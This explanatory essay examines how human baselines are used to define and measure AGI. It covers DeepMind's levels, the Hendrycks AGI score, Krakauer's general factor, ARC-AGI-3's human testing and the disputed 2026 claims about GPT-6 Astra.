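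The human benchmark also depends on the year. Genewein and colleagues call the human threshold "a moving target", because education and better technology make people more capable. If people may use any technology, they could build a superintelligence to do the task, so no machine could ever outperform them. Genewein and colleagues therefore compare AGI with individual people of today, and superintelligence with large groups limited to the technology of 2010.

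They also consider a definition of superintelligence that needs no date. A system would qualify if adding a large group of people to it made virtually no difference to the results. They decide against it, partly because people who use AI themselves might go on contributing until machines were far more advanced. The definition might also suggest that people would be obsolete, although someone would still have to decide which results were worth having.

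*The Relativity of AGI* goes further and calls human-level intelligence "a sociological comparison" that cannot define anything. People differ in culture, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or way to combine the scores. This is a good objection to the phrase "human-level" on its own, but testers can specify which people, tasks and scoring method they mean. When James Watt sold steam engines, he compared them with horses, which also differ. He settled on 33,000 foot-pounds of work per minute, more than most horses can keep up all day, and horsepower became a useful unit because the figure stayed fixed. A published human baseline can work the same way, but it is harder to construct because it has to cover many kinds of task, while Watt was interested in only one kind of work.

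### Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) uses several human standards instead of one. It rates how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it can do.

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
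| Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | better than everyone |

A chess program can be superhuman in its narrow field, but a "Competent AGI" must reach the second level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. "Skilled adults" are people who already have the skill in question, so the scheme would compare a translation program only with people who know both languages. Genewein and colleagues cite the second level when they define AGI by the median human, but the two standards differ for any skill that most people lack.

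Fletcher and Khan note that the scheme still doesn't settle which tasks count or how to sample them. A cognitive framework that Google DeepMind published in 2026 partly addresses this by listing ten faculties, including attention, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a broad sample of adults, then report where each system falls within the human range for each faculty. This produces a profile of each system without having to weight the faculties, but it may not show which of two uneven systems is more capable overall.

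### An AGI score from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures AI against a well-educated adult and combines the results into one number. The proposal starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities from a standard list of 16 and built ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI.

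| Domain | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | science, history, common sense | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | comprehension, clear prose | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | new problems, planning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | holding and changing information | 2% | 4% |
| Memory storage | retaining new information | 0% | 0% |
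| Memory retrieval | recalling facts without inventing them | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | interpreting and making images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues call this profile "jagged". GPT-5 scores full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the totals describe AI no later than 2025.

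Aguilera Briones credits the proposal with stating exactly which people it uses for comparison. Another strength is that it tests each ability separately, so it doesn't assume that a machine's abilities are correlated as people's are. However, Aguilera Briones points out that the proposal doesn't specify whether a machine need only do each task when prompted or must also act on its own initiative.

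The equal weights are a decision to favour breadth, and psychology doesn't require them. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the remaining 70% equally, GPT-5 would score 44% instead of 57%. If memory storage didn't count at all, it would score 63%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological model but gives half the weight to sensing and movement, so a system with full marks for thinking and none for sensing and movement would score 50%.

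An average also lets strengths in some domains make up for a complete failure in another, so *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative. One simple way to penalise gaps is to multiply the ten domain scores together and take the tenth root. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its total would be zero. That seems too harsh, since someone with severe amnesia can still reason well, but the ordinary average seems too lenient. The human model doesn't determine how much a missing ability should lower the total score.

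### Are tests made for people valid for machines?

A vocabulary test helps psychologists assess reasoning as well as word knowledge, because people work out the meanings of most words from context. A language model may know the same words because its training data included many dictionaries. Similarly, repeating a long string of digits is hard for a person, but a cheap phone can store millions of digits. In both cases, the machine can match a person's score for a different reason.

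Borsboom's question about construct validity, whether the ability a test is meant to measure causes the scores, therefore arises again for machines. A century of research supports some of these tests for people, but it can't show what causes a machine's score. Testers need new evidence for that, such as whether a model that does well on familiar reasoning puzzles also does well on unfamiliar ones.

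The standard of a well-educated adult may also be higher than most such adults can meet. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want abilities that well-educated people frequently have, not the combined knowledge of all of them. Yet their sample questions cover the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Many well-educated adults would miss at least one of these. If few people would score 100%, a machine could match a well-educated adult and still fall short of AGI on this scale.

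Fletcher and Khan object more broadly that benchmarks mostly use well-specified tasks, but people often show their intelligence most clearly when goals conflict, information is incomplete and nobody has explained the rules. For example, a manager may have to tell a grieving employee about a missed deadline. It would be difficult to write a marking scheme for how well even a person handled that conversation.

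### A general factor among AI models

Researchers can also treat AI benchmarks as a set of mental tests, with models in place of people. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did this with 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025 and 14 benchmarks. Most models had taken only some of the tests, so the table of scores was 42% complete. The main analysis covers five benchmarks, which test general knowledge, science, programming and two levels of mathematics, and the 19 models with scores on all five.

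Krakauer found a positive manifold among the models too. Krakauer then used principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis, to find the weighted total that best captures the differences among the models. This total, which Krakauer calls G, accounted for 90% of the differences, compared with the usual 40% to 60% for people.

A simple formula helps to interpret such figures. If $k$ tests all correlate with one another at $r$, the first component accounts for a share of

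$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

With four tests and a correlation of 0.90, the share is (1 + 2.7)/4, or about 92%. Krakauer reports this share for models released between March 2023 and March 2024.

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | Share of differences due to G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
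| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

This is the rise and fall in the title. According to Krakauer, developers at first improved their models in the same way, by making them larger, so all the scores rose together. Later, some developers concentrated on reasoning, and the scores began to separate.

The last figure depends on only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm the change. The change could also have arisen because the best models were approaching full marks on the older benchmarks, which leaves little difference between them to correlate. When Krakauer instead added the models one at a time to a growing group, G's share on the same four benchmarks stayed above 90%. Even 64% is not low by human standards, since four tests that correlated at 0.5 would give about 63%.

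Krakauer also takes the scores that remain after removing G as a sign of hidden specialisation, because 7 of the 10 correlations among them are negative. But removing G makes negative correlations likely. All five benchmarks count almost equally towards G, so each model's five remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above average on one must be below average on others. If the remaining scores vary about equally, their average correlation has to be about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The better evidence for specialisation is that some pairs of benchmarks are still positively correlated, including the advanced mathematics and science benchmarks.

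### Does G mean what *g* means?

If children aged 5 to 15 all took the same tests, the older ones would do better at nearly everything, so the scores would correlate strongly with each other and with shoe size. IQ tests avoid this problem by comparing people of the same age. Krakauer's models have the same problem because newer ones are better at almost everything. After Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time, G's share fell from 90% to 77%, which is still large.

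Other causes are harder to remove. The models learned from overlapping text, and their developers knew the benchmarks and tried to do well on them. Krakauer cites an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, who found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the differences among 591 models. They concluded that the benchmarks measure achievement, which is closer to accumulated knowledge than to the ability to solve new problems.

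Krakauer suggests that claims about models approaching AGI should be about the correlations among their scores. This doesn't work, because correlations depend on differences between the models' scores. If every model got full marks on every test, there would be no G, even though the models would be extremely capable, while a group of very weak models could have a strong G. Krakauer's scale for individual models runs from 0 for the weakest in the sample to 100 for the strongest, so no point on it represents human performance. Comparing a model with people still requires testing people.

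### How ARC Prize measured people

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, has an unusually detailed human baseline. A player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of allowed actions, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by trying things.

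ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco. In 90-minute sessions, participants tried each game once and earned an extra $5 for each one they solved. They got the same instructions as the AI systems.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, because a player who needs fewer has learned from less experience. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. A system gets 100% by finishing every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. The foundation originally used the second-best player as the baseline, but changed to the median so that one lucky run could not set the standard.

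ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two people beat each game. That is different from a typical person beating them all. According to its figures for the 25 public games, players completed 145 of 342 attempts (42%), and fewer than half of the players succeeded in 15 of the games.

The baseline also leaves out everyone who failed. Suppose ten people try a level and four finish it, in 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions. The baseline is 35 actions, but the median participant never finished. A score of 100% therefore represents someone who solves every game about as efficiently as the typical successful player, which is better than an ordinary person would do.

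### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports two scores for the model. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models and let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long conversations. In a run with the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average.

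The setup made more difference than how much the model reasoned. With the adapter and reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points above its best result in the standard setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect in an earlier model, from retaining the reasoning and condensing the conversation. Zeng and colleagues reached 99% on the public games with older Claude models by having them write each game's rules as a program and test it.

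News reports often confused the two setups. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard setup. The correct comparison was between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

The score with the adapter seems fairer to compare with the human baseline. Every human participant could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier without writing it down, but the standard setup deprives a model of this ability. ARC Prize still has a good reason to keep the standard setup, because it shows how different companies' models compare under the same conditions. ARC Prize also thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard setup.

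In a third setup, Astra could run its own code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. The human participants could not run code and had no scratch pad, so ARC Prize says this result reflects the model and its tools together. Comparing it with human performance would require testing programmers who could also run code.

### The claims of September 2026

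After the release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI: "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". As the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize described the model as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", but ARC Prize wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". These statements are consistent because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games test only a small part of that ability because they have fixed rules, a definite goal and no chance. The foundation had also said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

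AGI Society lists Astra's other scores as 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores can't show whether Astra is human-level without human scores for comparison. For example, 41.4% on AutomationBench would be excellent if skilled people get 30%, but poor if they get 95%.

AGI Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. The proof is impressive evidence of what AI can do, but doesn't show that Astra could have found it.

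The AI researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage had proposed a more demanding test of ten very different tasks, and said that success in at least eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. A list like this has an advantage over an announcement because both sides can agree on the threshold before they see the results.

### Later results

The gap between the setups has narrowed only a little. By December 2026, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, the leading models had these scores:

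| Model | Standard setup | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, although users complained of faults in the model.

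ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Replacing a test once machines pass it is reasonable if the definition of AGI stays the same and each test samples another part of it, even though this can look like raising the standard. But ARC Prize's definition covers skills that people can acquire, and many people never have an important new idea. If ordinary participants can't pass a test of invention, a machine could fail it and still be at the human level.

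### Is human-level AI already here?

Some researchers had made the claim well before Astra. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued that AI had already reached human-level intelligence. They reasoned that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or competence at everything, since no person has either. Blaise Agüera y Arcas dates AGI even earlier, to the first large language models. He told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning a system that masters it gains a much broader range of abilities.

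Whether a system is human-level depends on its whole profile of abilities. It is unfair to demand more of a machine than of a person, but applying this principle to one ability at a time can excuse too much. Some people cannot form new memories, some cannot see, and some have never learned to plan ahead. A defender could therefore excuse each of a machine's weaknesses by finding someone who shares it, even if no single person has all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues found that AI systems' profiles were very unlike a person's, at least in 2025.

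Other researchers told Musser that current systems do not qualify. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. He expects it to be more compact than a person, to have read less, and to learn and reason better. That may be a good research goal, but it exceeds human performance, so a system can miss it without being below the human level.

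Ben Goertzel said that Astra lacked a creative spark and only did things he could have done himself, though it did them faster. Goertzel is an AI researcher, so a system limited to what he can do could still be far above the median adult. It has become harder to say that AI in general lacks a creative spark. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Alpöge's role makes it difficult to say how much of the creativity was Claude's, but few people have ever contributed to anything comparable.

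Most of this disagreement is about what standard a machine must meet. Chen and colleagues ask whether it is as capable as an ordinary person, who is ignorant of most subjects. Bach wants it to learn more efficiently than any person, and Goertzel wants it to be original. They could all accept the same test results and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

### Why people keep using the human standard

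Hendrycks and colleagues describe humans as the only existing example of general intelligence. Yann LeCun would dispute the word "general", but hardly anyone denies that people are intelligent, so a definition that gave most people a very low score would need a good explanation. A mathematical definition has no agreed example to check it against, especially when its ranking of agents may change with the programming language.

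Comparing AI with people also answers practical questions. Employers want to know whether a machine can do a job, and teachers want to know whether it can do their students' homework. Fletcher and Khan describe the "Economic Turing Test" of Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI system passes if an employer hires it for a job without realising that it is not a person. Mann would speak of "transformative AI" once AI could pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by how much money they involve.

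An exact standard that doesn't refer to human performance can be worse than one that does. Fletcher and Khan also discuss leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but a mediocre product could meet this standard if it had a monopoly, and a brilliant one would fail if its makers gave it away.

A flawed human baseline can still show changes in AI performance. In the standard setup, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September and 81.2% by December. The 100% mark may not represent a typical person, but a rise this large on the same games shows that models became much better at learning unfamiliar games. Perplexity also shows progress, but it doesn't provide a useful comparison with people.

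A human baseline becomes less useful once machines pass it. Two systems may differ greatly yet both score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Testers can sometimes still measure how far a machine beats the baseline, as when Astra needed half as many actions. They cannot do this for a problem no person has solved. Mathematicians had tried without success to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, so there is no median human time for a proof.
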